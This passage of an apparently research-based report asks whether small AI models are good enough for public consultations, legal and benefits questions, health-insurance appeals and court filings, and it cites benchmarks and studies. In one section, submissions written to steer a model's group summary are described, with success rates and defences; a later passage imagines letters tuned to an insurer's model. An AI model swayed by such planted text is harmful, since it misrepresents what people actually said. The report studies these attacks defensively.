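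Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as the mediator and earned a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The AI's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced mediator.

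Taking part also brought people closer to agreement. The difference between the shares of a group on either side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions didn't converge. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, equal to their share of the participants, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Letting people object to a draft therefore seems to help with the minority problem, whereas choosing a different model did not.

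Tessler and colleagues built their system on Chinchilla, a model that was already dated when the study came out. After they fine-tuned it on people's ratings, it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they gave only written instructions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, too many to count as a small model today, but the comparison, like the DeBERTa judge, supports the conclusion that training on a particular task can make up for a considerable gap in general ability.

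The procedure may have mattered more than the model. According to the essay, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged in the rounds that the human mediator won, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having any good mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) criticises the study for ignoring differences between parts of the population, and warns that a consensus may reflect only the views of an elite. The system also doesn't check facts, so misinformed participants may produce an inaccurate statement.

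A city has far more than five participants, so the essay suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, and then combining the statements in groups of ten until one is left. This would suit small models because they would never have to read more than a few pages at once, and residents could inspect the statements at every level. But a rare view could be lost in any of three rounds of drafting instead of just one, and the essay calls for tests in real settings.

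### Where stronger models did better

The most relevant recent test suggests that more capable models are better at one part of the work. Najera and colleagues gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were near the frontier at the time, while Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium were older and less capable.

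All four models could tell whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. They matched the researchers' hand labels on about 93% to 96% of 150 comments, and Mistral did best. There appears to be little room for improvement on this part of the task, so a small newspaper that only wants to know how many people were for and against the rule has no reason to pay for a frontier model.

The models differed much more when they had to sort each comment's main argument into one of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up. Gemini chose the same category as the researchers for 70% of the comments, GPT-5.4 for 63%, Llama for 55% and Mistral for 41%. If those rates hold for all 1,260 comments, Gemini would misfile about 380 and Mistral about 740. An official who relied on Mistral would know how many people opposed the rule but could easily get their reasons wrong, and might then change the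 wrong part of it.

This is a single test on one subject. Comments often make several arguments, and even with the experts' list, all four models chose the same category for only 30% of them, so "accuracy" here partly means agreeing with one reasonable reading. Llama and GPT-5.4 were only eight points apart, about the same as the gap between the two frontier models. Newer small models may well do better than Llama, but a civic group that wants to report people's reasons should first test its model on about a hundred comments that volunteers have sorted by hand.

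Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having a person review the comments that the models label differently. In a follow-up with 40 comments, a human reader changed 21 labels after seeing the models' suggestions, and nine of the new labels expressed an idea that had not come up in anyone's first attempt. A volunteer with three cheap models may therefore produce a better account of the arguments than one expensive model used alone.

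### When somebody wants a particular result

A consultation becomes adversarial when somebody cares more about getting a particular result than an accurate one. The simplest way to distort it is to invent residents. A company that opposes the high street plan could have a model write a thousand letters, each in a different style. A more capable summariser wouldn't help much, because a convincing letter from an invented resident looks just like a real one. Checking identities helps, and Polis lets organisers require participants to log in, though this probably puts some people off. Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations because of doubts about the integrity of the votes, but others may have been manipulated without anyone noticing.

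A hostile participant can also try to steer the summary by writing a submission aimed at the model instead of human readers. Gudiño, Zambrano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. They replaced one opinion in each small group with a text of this kind and checked whether the group's common statement changed position. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the position changed in 57.9% of cases. Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable with every model tested, which is worrying because the wording of a summary matters most in those groups.

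The researchers then added defences one at a time. A filter caught more than 99% of the hostile texts, but the share of statements with the wrong position fell only to 47.7%, so hostile texts that got through can't explain most of the remaining errors. A more likely cause is that the small model is bad at working out what the majority thinks, a weakness that Gudiño and colleagues also mention. Converting each opinion into a position and a list of reasons reduced the share to 41.6%, and training the model to count the positions before writing reduced it to 20.2%. However, the full set of defences also changed about 15% of statements when nobody was attacking.

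Gudiño and colleagues tested only light models, so it is still unclear whether small models are easier to steer than frontier models. The groups in their tests also had just three to six members, so a single hostile text made up a large part of what the model read. A civic group can limit the damage by having the model classify each comment separately and using ordinary software to add up the results. A text that tricks the model then changes only one vote out of several thousand. Hostile texts can still distort the written summary, where a gap in capability could matter more over time. Gudiño and colleagues warn that attackers will study any published filter and learn to get around it, so a group that installs one and never updates it will gradually lose its protection.

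Participants can also gain influence by exaggerating if a system adds up how strongly people feel, for example by claiming to be outraged by every alternative. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, which makes exaggeration less effective, but it still relies on people describing their opinions honestly. The later essay lists insincere participants as an unsolved problem and questions whether people would act in good faith when a real decision is at stake.

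Finally, the sponsor may have an interest in the result. Before any model is used, a council that has already ordered bollards for its high street can choose the opening statements, reject awkward ones from residents and decide which neighbourhoods to invite. Gelauff shows how much a Polis result depends on such choices. With free text, the council also chooses the model and the categories. The four models in Najera and colleagues' test agreed on whether a comment was for or against the rule in more than 90% of cases, but they organised the arguments quite differently, so a sponsor could try several models and publish the most convenient version.

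If the council publishes the comments, a local newspaper can use a small model to check the numbers for and against in an afternoon. Volunteers reading a random sample of a few hundred comments would be better at checking a claim about opponents' main objections.

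## How reliable are AI tools for benefits, legal and official questions?

When a tenant who isn't yet in a dispute asks how much notice a landlord must give, the tool only has to find the answer in the law and explain it correctly. Insurance appeals and court cases are different because an opponent argues back.

Many people already ask general chatbots such questions. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 respondents had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those, about one in six, had used a chatbot for help. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The chatbot users asked about faulty goods, deposits, evictions and dismissals, and often wanted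 help drafting a letter.

JUSTICE did not assess whether the chatbots' answers were right. Chatbot users used 3.7 sources of help on average, against 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute, and only 6% relied on a chatbot alone, so most had some chance of noticing a mistake. But fewer of them had asked a solicitor (34% against 45%), who would be the best person to notice one.

### The parts of a tool

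A tool built for such questions usually has four parts: a collection of sources, such as statutes, official guidance and forms; a search, called retrieval, that picks out the passages most relevant to the question; a language model that uses those passages to write an answer; and a rule for when the tool should do something other than answer.

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the tool four options: answer, ask for a missing fact, decline a question outside its scope, or refer the user to a person. For example, if a tenant asks whether a rent increase is legal but doesn't say when the last one took effect, the tool may need to ask for the date first.

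GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, draws only on guidance from the government's website. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Assessors accept an answer only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many rejected answers cover only part of the question. The team credits both its data scientists and better underlying models for the improvement, but doesn't separate the two effects.

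Each part of a tool can fail independently. The collection may lack a new rule, the search may find a rule from another state, the model may misread the right rule, or the tool may answer a question it should have passed to an adviser. A frontier model mainly reduces misreading, so it improves a tool less when the other failures are common.

### Small models on official guidance

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on questions about UK government services. A language model generated 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 government web pages on subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. The 11 models had to answer from memory. Another model split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer. The score, out of 1, combines the share of claims that the reference supports with a rough measure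 of how much of the reference the answer covers.

| Model | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.829 | 0.923 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.797 | 0.933 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 |

An 8-billion-parameter model scored about as well as one nearly nine times its size and better on average than GPT-5.2. The Open Data Institute, which took part in the research, concluded that small and large models, open or closed, can all perform the task adequately.

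That conclusion probably overrates the small models. Llama 3.1 8B judged all the answers, including its own, which may have raised its score. It also seems to have been a lenient judge, and lenient judging makes good and bad models look more alike. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored highest even though it made almost 17 more claims per answer than the reference answers contained, and a typical reference was only about 500 characters long. Unless most of the extra claims were repetitions, the judge must have accepted some that the reference didn't support.

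Some answers were also very bad, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.2 had the highest median in the table but a lower average than most of the other models, because its typical answer was nearly perfect but a minority were poor. A high median doesn't help a claimant who gets one of the poor answers. The models hardly ever declined to answer. Kimi K2 declined most often, in 1.4% of cases, and Qwen3-32B never did.

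### Small models on legal documents

*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) tested seven open models and two cheap commercial ones on three tasks. The models had to decide whether a contract clause supported a statement, choose which of five legal rulings a court was citing, and list the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated. Vaddi tried five ways of prompting each model and three samples of questions for each task. The 405 experiments cost $62 in total.

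OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest average accuracy (47.2%). Qwen3-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion of them at a time, averaged 46.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The averages are low because no model could do the human rights task, where an answer counted only if its list was exactly right. On contracts, Qwen3-A3B scored 77.5% and GPT-4o-mini 76.6%. On court rulings, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.2% and Qwen3-A3B 55.8%, but Qwen3-A3B scored higher when both models were given three worked examples first.

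This is good evidence that a small model can match a cheap commercial one, but the study tested no frontier models. It also shows that size is a poor predictor of performance among small models. Nemotron-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, scored lowest at 17.7%, partly because about a sixth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Fine-tuning seems to help more than extra size. Legal-BERT, an older model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the court rulings task, scored 75.3% on it, compared with a best result of 71.2% in Vaddi's experiments.

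Retrieval raised accuracy on contracts by 5 to 6 percentage points and lowered it on court rulings by 8 to 9. However, the search looked through other examples from the same data set instead of an authoritative collection of law. The result therefore suggests that distracting passages can lower accuracy, and a tool that finds the right statute may well do better.

### Larger gaps on Colombian law

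UK government guidance is in English and all over the web, so even small models have probably seen much of it in training. Colombian law is a harder test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without search access on 1,042 questions. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and legal experts reviewed them. There were 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and 737 that required a written answer.

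| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Correctness of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.905 | 0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.859 | 0.451 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.856 | 0.389 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.754 | 0.354 |
| Nemotron 49B | 0.695 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.662 | 0.352 |
| Command R | 0.577 | 0.329 |

GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, was statistically level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on multiple choice. It was further behind on written answers, which are what a claimant would receive. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) found a similar difference with UK public health guidance, where the best models got more than 90% of multiple-choice questions right but did worse on written answers.

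A correctness score of 0.45 measures how closely an answer's content agrees with an expert's, not the share of answers that were right, and automatic scoring of this kind can be harsh. A separate automatic judge rated 8.8% of a sample of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while human experts rated 41.8% useful. The experts and the automatic judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the scores.

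The models differed most in their legal citations. Manrique and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check 5,140 of them and found that 53.2% were correct. Another 45.2% referred to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% to one that didn't exist. GPT-5.4's own citations were correct 90.3% of the time and Nemotron 49B's only 23.1%, but human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 had marked its own answers more severely than most others.

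Much of a frontier model's advantage here may come from memory, which would weaken the argument for using one. The hardest written questions included which judge wrote a particular ruling and which article of a 2022 statute listed a mediator's duties. A tool with the statute in its collection can look up the article, so its model doesn't have to remember it. These models answered without the sources, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if they had them.

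Taking the most common answer from all 15 models was less accurate than using Gemini alone. It got 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions right, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Several cheap models can still be useful for finding public comments that a person should read, but their agreement on a point of law is weak evidence that they are right.

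Users can't easily spot the errors either. Manrique and colleagues also scored how directly each answer addressed the question, and these scores had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the answer was correct.

### Improving the tool without changing the model

Liang and colleagues tested how much the parts of a tool other than the model matter. They wrote 2,000 questions about renting a home in the Australian state of New South Wales and set aside 300 for the final test. Every version of their tool used Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that did well on UK guidance. The first version answered from the passages it had retrieved, and later versions added one safeguard at a time. Two legal experts assessed the responses.

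| Safeguard added | Right answers | Trustworthy responses | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| Check that sources fit the place, type of tenancy and topic | 83.0% | 65.7% | 15.7% |
| Build the answer from selected evidence | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% |
| Check important statements against the cited source | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% |
| Choose whether to answer, ask, decline or refer | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% |

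A response counted as trustworthy only if it met every requirement that applied to it: stating the law correctly, citing sources that supported its claims and judging correctly whether to answer. Serious errors included an invented citation, an unsupported deadline and a confident answer to a question that left out a fact needed to answer it.

All the safeguards together produced only five more right answers out of 300, which could be due to chance. But they produced 71 more trustworthy responses and reduced the number with serious errors from 62 to 17. A tenant who takes a correct answer to a landlord or an adviser needs to show where it comes from. The improvement came entirely from changes a small organisation could make without paying for a better model.

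The final version would still be risky to use unsupervised. At its error rate, a service handling 10,000 questions a year would give about 570 responses with serious errors. Real tenants also describe their problems less clearly than the test questions did. Liang and colleagues didn't put a frontier model through the same steps, so the study can't show whether safeguards matter as much with a stronger model, or how many of the remaining 17 errors a stronger model would have avoided.

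### Rules that change or differ by place

An official tool can be badly wrong about the law in its own city. New York City launched a chatbot to help businesses comply with city rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup found that it was giving illegal advice. According to its answers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

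More recent tests of voting questions show that the leading AI companies' products also have trouble with local rules. In the United States, registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change with every election (States United, *AI and Elections*). Before the November 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

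According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of that report, 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

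Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results from the ordinary website. The test doesn't cleanly measure frontier ability, because the chatbots may not have been running their makers' strongest models. Still, Anthropic makes some of the most capable models, and its product had the highest error rate of the three.

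Chatbots that search the web can still give wrong answers if they find bad pages. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. Many of the errors came from websites that seemed to have been written with AI. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information, but their chatbots still made significant errors.

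Stronger models seem to make fewer mistakes. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found GPT-5.5 the most accurate of the models it tested, while Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Overall, 29% of the answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but more than half of these were accurate and only left out something useful, such as a deadline. In an earlier test, reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), a majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. The tests used different questions, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly.

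The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally use a curated, verified database instead of the open web. He added that most voters won't spend hours in the county clerk's office, so an imperfect tool may still be better than what they would otherwise do. A small model that reads the clerk's current list of deadlines has information that a frontier model may lack, and a local newspaper could maintain such a list for its county. None of these tests included a tool of that kind.

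### Answers that depend on how the user writes

Two people with the same income and family should get the same answer about a benefit. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that language models don't always give one. They took 8,011 real conversations with chatbots, placed each one before the same set of questions, and compared the answers that two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, gave to different groups of users. The benefits questions included all the facts needed to decide whether the person qualified.

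Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for a benefit than they were to tell men, although eligibility didn't depend on gender. On legal questions, however, Llama 3 was more likely to give women and non-binary people the answer that helped their side of a dispute. The researchers also tested questions about medicine, politics and salaries. Across the five subjects, some groups got significantly different answers to more than half of the questions in a subject.

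With so many conversations, a difference can be statistically significant and still be small. For salary advice, the largest average difference was just over $400. The legal questions were ones the models had been least certain about, so the results probably overstate how often a typical legal answer would change. Some users may also have stated their gender or ethnicity outright, so the models may not have been reacting only to style.

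Even a small bias matters in a service with many thousands of users, and no individual could detect it from a single answer. It is unclear whether a stronger model would help, because Kearney and colleagues tested no frontier model. On benefits questions, the newer Qwen3 was more sensitive to users' identities than Llama 3. Researchers at MIT are studying whether chatbots' election answers also vary by user, but they told Hsu that it was too early for firm conclusions (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

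A benefits tool can avoid much of the problem by collecting the relevant facts on a form and giving the model only those facts. Ordinary software can apply a fixed rule such as an income limit, so that neither the user's style nor the model's ability affects the result.

### Where a better model is worth paying for

A stronger model is most useful when the tool already has the right sources but the case is complicated. In the Colombian test, nearly all the models did worst on questions that involved resolving conflicts between laws or applying several principles at once, but the leading models still did better than the rest on these questions. A legal-aid office could therefore use a small model for routine questions about deadlines and forms, and send cases with conflicting rules or unusual facts to a frontier model or, preferably, a lawyer.

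Stronger models also produce fewer wrong citations, but a complete collection of statutes and a check of each citation may achieve much of the same improvement for less money. Someone has to keep the collection up to date, because even a tool with a stronger model needs the new text of a rule that changed last month. If an organisation mostly answers routine questions about local rules and can afford only a frontier model or a part-time editor for its sources, it should probably choose the editor.

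An organisation needs a separate test for whether the tool answers when it should not. Before launch, it can write a few dozen questions that lack an important fact or fall outside the tool's scope, and count how often the tool answers them anyway. If a wrong answer could make someone lose their home or several months of benefits, an adviser should check the tool's answer before the person acts on it, even if the tool uses the best model available.

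## Can a modest tool win an appeal against a health insurer?

In the United States, a health insurer can refuse to cover treatment beforehand, when a doctor requests approval (prior authorisation), or afterwards, when the bill arrives. Suppose a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy and the insurer approves only 12. The patient or the doctor can file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer stands by its decision, people with private insurance can often take the case to an independent external reviewer.

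Both sides now use AI in such disputes. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes clinics using AI to prepare requests, insurers using it to assess them and patients using it to draft appeals. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large insurers used AI for some purpose. Fewer used it for the decisions that patients appeal, with 44% using it to judge claims and 37% using it for prior authorisation.

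Some patients have sued over this. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses UnitedHealth Group of using AI in place of medical professionals to override doctors' decisions about necessary care. KFF reported in May 2026 that such cases were still pending.

### Why filing matters more than the letter

Most patients never appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare insurance. In 2024, these plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. Mello and colleagues report nearly 82% for 2023.

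These percentages work out to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Perfect letters that won every appeal would have added about 90,000 reversals. Doubling the number of appeals would have added about 190,000, even if the new ones had succeeded only half as often. A tool that gets people to send an ordinary letter could therefore do more good than one that improves the letters of people who would have appealed anyway.

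This calculation assumes that the refusals nobody appealed would have been at least half as likely to be reversed as the ones people did appeal. That may be wrong, because people probably appeal when they or their doctors think they have a good case. KFF also points out that some original requests may have lacked a required document. If that document arrived with the appeal, it may have mattered much more than the appeal letter.

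Appeals succeed much less often with other kinds of insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers individual plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and customers appealed at least 263,000 of them, or 0.3%. The insurers upheld 66% of the appealed refusals. Better letters could help more here, but they can't fix every problem. Of the reasons insurers gave for refusals, 13% were that the plan excluded the service and 25% were administrative, such as missing information. Only 5% concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary.

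Surveys suggest that many people don't know they can appeal. The American Hospital Association's *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials* (2026) summarises a survey of nearly 4,600 people by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. About half of those who had been refused coverage appealed. That share is far higher than in the insurers' data, probably because people remember a refused operation better than a rejected duplicate bill. Those who didn't appeal were often unsure whether they had the right to or whether it would make any difference. A small model can explain the right and draft a letter, even if it can't produce better arguments than the insurer's model.

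### Predicting which appeals will succeed

A patient deciding whether to appeal would also want to know the chances of winning. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) trained small models to predict the results of external appeals, using nearly 74,000 case summaries from New York and California. Most summaries revealed the result, so Gartner marked the parts of 1,000 summaries that a patient would have known before appealing. One model learned from these to extract similar background from the rest. Other models then learned to predict from this background whether the reviewer would uphold or reverse the refusal, or to label the description as too vague. The table shows their accuracy on 9,745 test cases.

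| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 135 million | 74.0% |
| DistilBERT | 67 million | 73.3% |
| Legal-BERT (small) | 35 million | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given two examples | not published | 53.2% |

Even the largest of the three fine-tuned models has less than a hundredth as many parameters as a model that fits on a home graphics card. GPT-4o-mini did no better than always predicting "upheld", which would have been right 53.1% of the time. However, it was a small, cheap model from July 2024, and Gartner didn't test any frontier model on this task. The result is good evidence that training on thousands of similar cases helps, but a current frontier model might still do better than all four.

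A model with 74% accuracy gets about one case in four wrong, and a patient who believes a wrong prediction may give up on treatment they need. Gartner advises people who desperately need coverage to ignore the prediction and find an expert. The models are safer for small bills, where patients often don't bother to appeal because they assume they will lose.

Reviewers had reversed 45% of the refusals in Gartner's test set, so a patient who loses an internal appeal still has a reasonable chance of winning an external one. The patients in that set had persisted longer than most and may have had stronger cases. Still, in the marketplace data, customers filed an external appeal after only 4% of the internal appeals they lost. A tool that reminded them of this option could help more than one that wrote a better first letter.

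### Tools that write the appeal

Gartner notes that some reviewers give appeal letters little weight, so a generic one does no harm with them, but that a letter's quality becomes critical when a reviewer might otherwise miss something important.

*Large Language Models to Help Appeal Denied Radiotherapy Services* (Kiser, Waters and colleagues, 2024) tested several OpenAI models by having them write appeal letters for 20 invented patients. Three radiation oncologists scored the letters without knowing which model had written them. The oncologists found the letters from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 useful, but GPT-4's were better reasoned and closer to being ready to send. All the models were bad at citing relevant medical research, even the version of GPT-4 that could search the web.

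The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 53 letters by radiation oncologists. This version invented more details and did worse than the other models on every measure. Fine-tuning probably helped Gartner's models because they had about 64,000 cases and only had to choose one of three labels. With 53 letters, a model may learn to sound like a specialist without learning the medicine. A charity with a few dozen successful letters would probably do better to use them as templates than to fine-tune a model on them.

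Fight Health Insurance is a free service that drafts appeals against insurers' denials. Weissmann (2024), in *Fight Health Insurance*, interviewed its creator, the software engineer Holden Karau, who spent about $10,000 and a year of nights and weekends on it. An early version argued that an insurer should cover a procedure because of the "llama llama virus", which doesn't exist. Karau then trained the model on California's published external review decisions, which describe the diagnosis, the treatment and the reviewer's reasoning. Users provide their denial letter and can add plan documents and an account of their situation. The tool then writes several drafts for them to edit.

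According to ZenML's *Using LLMs to Combat Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a software company's summary of a talk about the project, Karau rents powerful hardware for training but runs the finished model on consumer graphics cards. This keeps the service cheap but limits the size of the model. Users confirm the facts the tool extracts from their denial letter, which catches some mistakes. They must also supply their medical history, which most people can't recall accurately, so Karau plans to have the tool ask specific questions. The training data cover only disputes about medical necessity, so they are less useful for a claim with a wrong billing code.

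Little is known about how well the service works. About 300 people had used it when Weissmann first spoke to Karau, and a few weeks later Karau had heard of some approvals, but there was no count of wins and losses. IntuitionLabs' *AI Prior Authorization Appeals Templates* reports that two other services, Claimable and Counterforce Health, claim success rates of more than 80% and about 70% to 75% respectively, and warns readers to treat both figures as marketing. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that the tools improve anyone's chances, since Medicare Advantage insurers already reverse about 81% of the refusals that people appeal.

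One patient's experience suggests that finding the right fact can matter more than writing a persuasive letter. Stateline's *AI vs. AI* describes how Mathew Evins learned two days before back surgery that his insurer wouldn't cover it. An appeal with his doctor failed, as did a letter he wrote with an AI chatbot. He then went to Sheer Health, a company that uses AI and human staff, which found a coding error in his medical records. The insurer approved the surgery about three weeks later. A stronger chatbot might not have helped if Evins hadn't given it the records.

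Patients can get some of this evidence with very simple software. ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* fills in a form letter requesting the insurer's file on the case, which may include internal notes and phone recordings. Some patients won after recordings showed that company staff had introduced errors into their cases.

### When both sides automate

The main objection to relying on modest tools is that insurers will respond with AI of their own. Mello and colleagues fear that AI will make it cheaper and easier to deny or delay care. *Administrative AI* (2026), a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), describes "bot wars" in which automated systems on both sides multiply the messages about a single request. Each round of a prior authorisation request costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the clinic or hospital $20 to $30.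 Workshop participants feared that AI would make each round cheaper but increase the number of rounds. In the Stateline report, the Harvard law professor Carmel Shachar calls this an "AI-enabled treadmill".

Accounts of the bot wars are based on participants' impressions, not measurements, and appeals were already becoming more common before chatbots. InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims* cites a Commonwealth Fund finding that Medicare Advantage appeals per member have nearly doubled since 2016.

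More appeals could also discourage wrongful refusals. About 91% of Medicare Advantage refusals now stand, mostly because nobody appeals them. If patients appealed half of all refusals and won as often as they do now, about 60% would stand. The success rate would probably fall as weaker cases came in, but refusing valid requests would still save insurers less money than it does today. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, which summarizes an earlier article by Mello and colleagues, lists discouraging wrongful refusals among the possible benefits of AI. It also notes that no public data show whether AI has made outcomes better or worse.

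A better model would matter more if insurers rewrote their refusals in response to the appeals they lost, although the policy's terms and the patient's records limit how much they can change. If the insurer refused a scan because a document was missing, any tool that detects the omission can fix the problem. The dispute over 12 or 18 sessions of physical therapy leaves more room for argument. PHTI expects AI to have limited impact on the most contested clinical cases. For these, GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 suggests a stronger model is worth paying for, preferably with a doctor to check the letter.

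Insurers that can predict who will appeal could also refuse the requests of people who probably won't, and no letter-writing tool can counter that. Mello and colleagues describe a related problem with tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. If the predictions depend on how often an insurer granted appeals in the past, the insurer has an incentive to keep rejecting them, because patients whose tool predicts failure may not appeal. A more accurate model could therefore make things worse.

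Too many appeals could overwhelm the reviewers. If marketplace customers took 40% of their lost appeals to an external reviewer instead of 4%, external reviews would rise from about 6,000 a year to 60,000. Reviewers with less time per case might miss a crucial test result on page 80 of a medical record, so a tool that finds it and puts it in the appeal's first paragraph would help. A stronger model would probably be better at this, although a patient who knows the case well can do it too. Insurers might also approve more requests because reviewing them costs too much. That would help patients with modest tools, but PHTI's participants worried that it would increase medical spending.

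Capability would probably matter most if AI replaced the human reviewers. A patient's tool could then look for wording that the insurer's model tends to accept, and the insurer could retrain its model to resist that wording. In the consultation tests by Gudiño and colleagues, a single text aimed at a small model often changed the model's summary of a group's position, so such attempts may well work at first. The insurer would have the advantage in a longer contest, because it could test thousands of letters on its own model while a patient may get only one or two attempts.

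Several states have passed laws to prevent this. Illinois, for example, allows only a qualified clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. But Mello and colleagues warn that human review can become a formality when AI has already summarised the file and suggested an answer. KFF adds that most workers with employer insurance are in plans that state laws may not cover, and that Congress may override some of those laws. The federal government is also paying AI companies to handle some prior authorisation decisions for traditional Medicare in six states.

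External review gives privately insured patients some protection even if their insurer automates its decisions. If the external reviewer is a doctor who reads the records, a patient with a modest tool doesn't need to beat the insurer's model. This protection would be much weaker if reviewers relied on AI summaries to keep up with a large number of appeals.

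## Does AI help people without lawyers win in court?

A patient who loses an appeal to an insurer can often ask an outside reviewer to look at the records. Someone who sues an employer or fights an eviction faces an opponent who can answer every argument, usually through a lawyer. Many people have no lawyer of their own, but since late 2022 they have been able to ask a chatbot to write their court papers.

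### More lawsuits, similar results

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoner suits. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved somebody without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

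In nearly all the additional cases, the person without a lawyer was the one suing. Most were the kinds of cases that people already brought without lawyers, such as civil rights and employment discrimination claims. Self-representation hardly increased in fields such as patents and product liability. Shah and Levy argue that writing the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is a large part of the work in simpler cases, so a tool that writes complaints makes the most difference there.

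The results of these cases changed much less than their number.

| Result for the self-represented side | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

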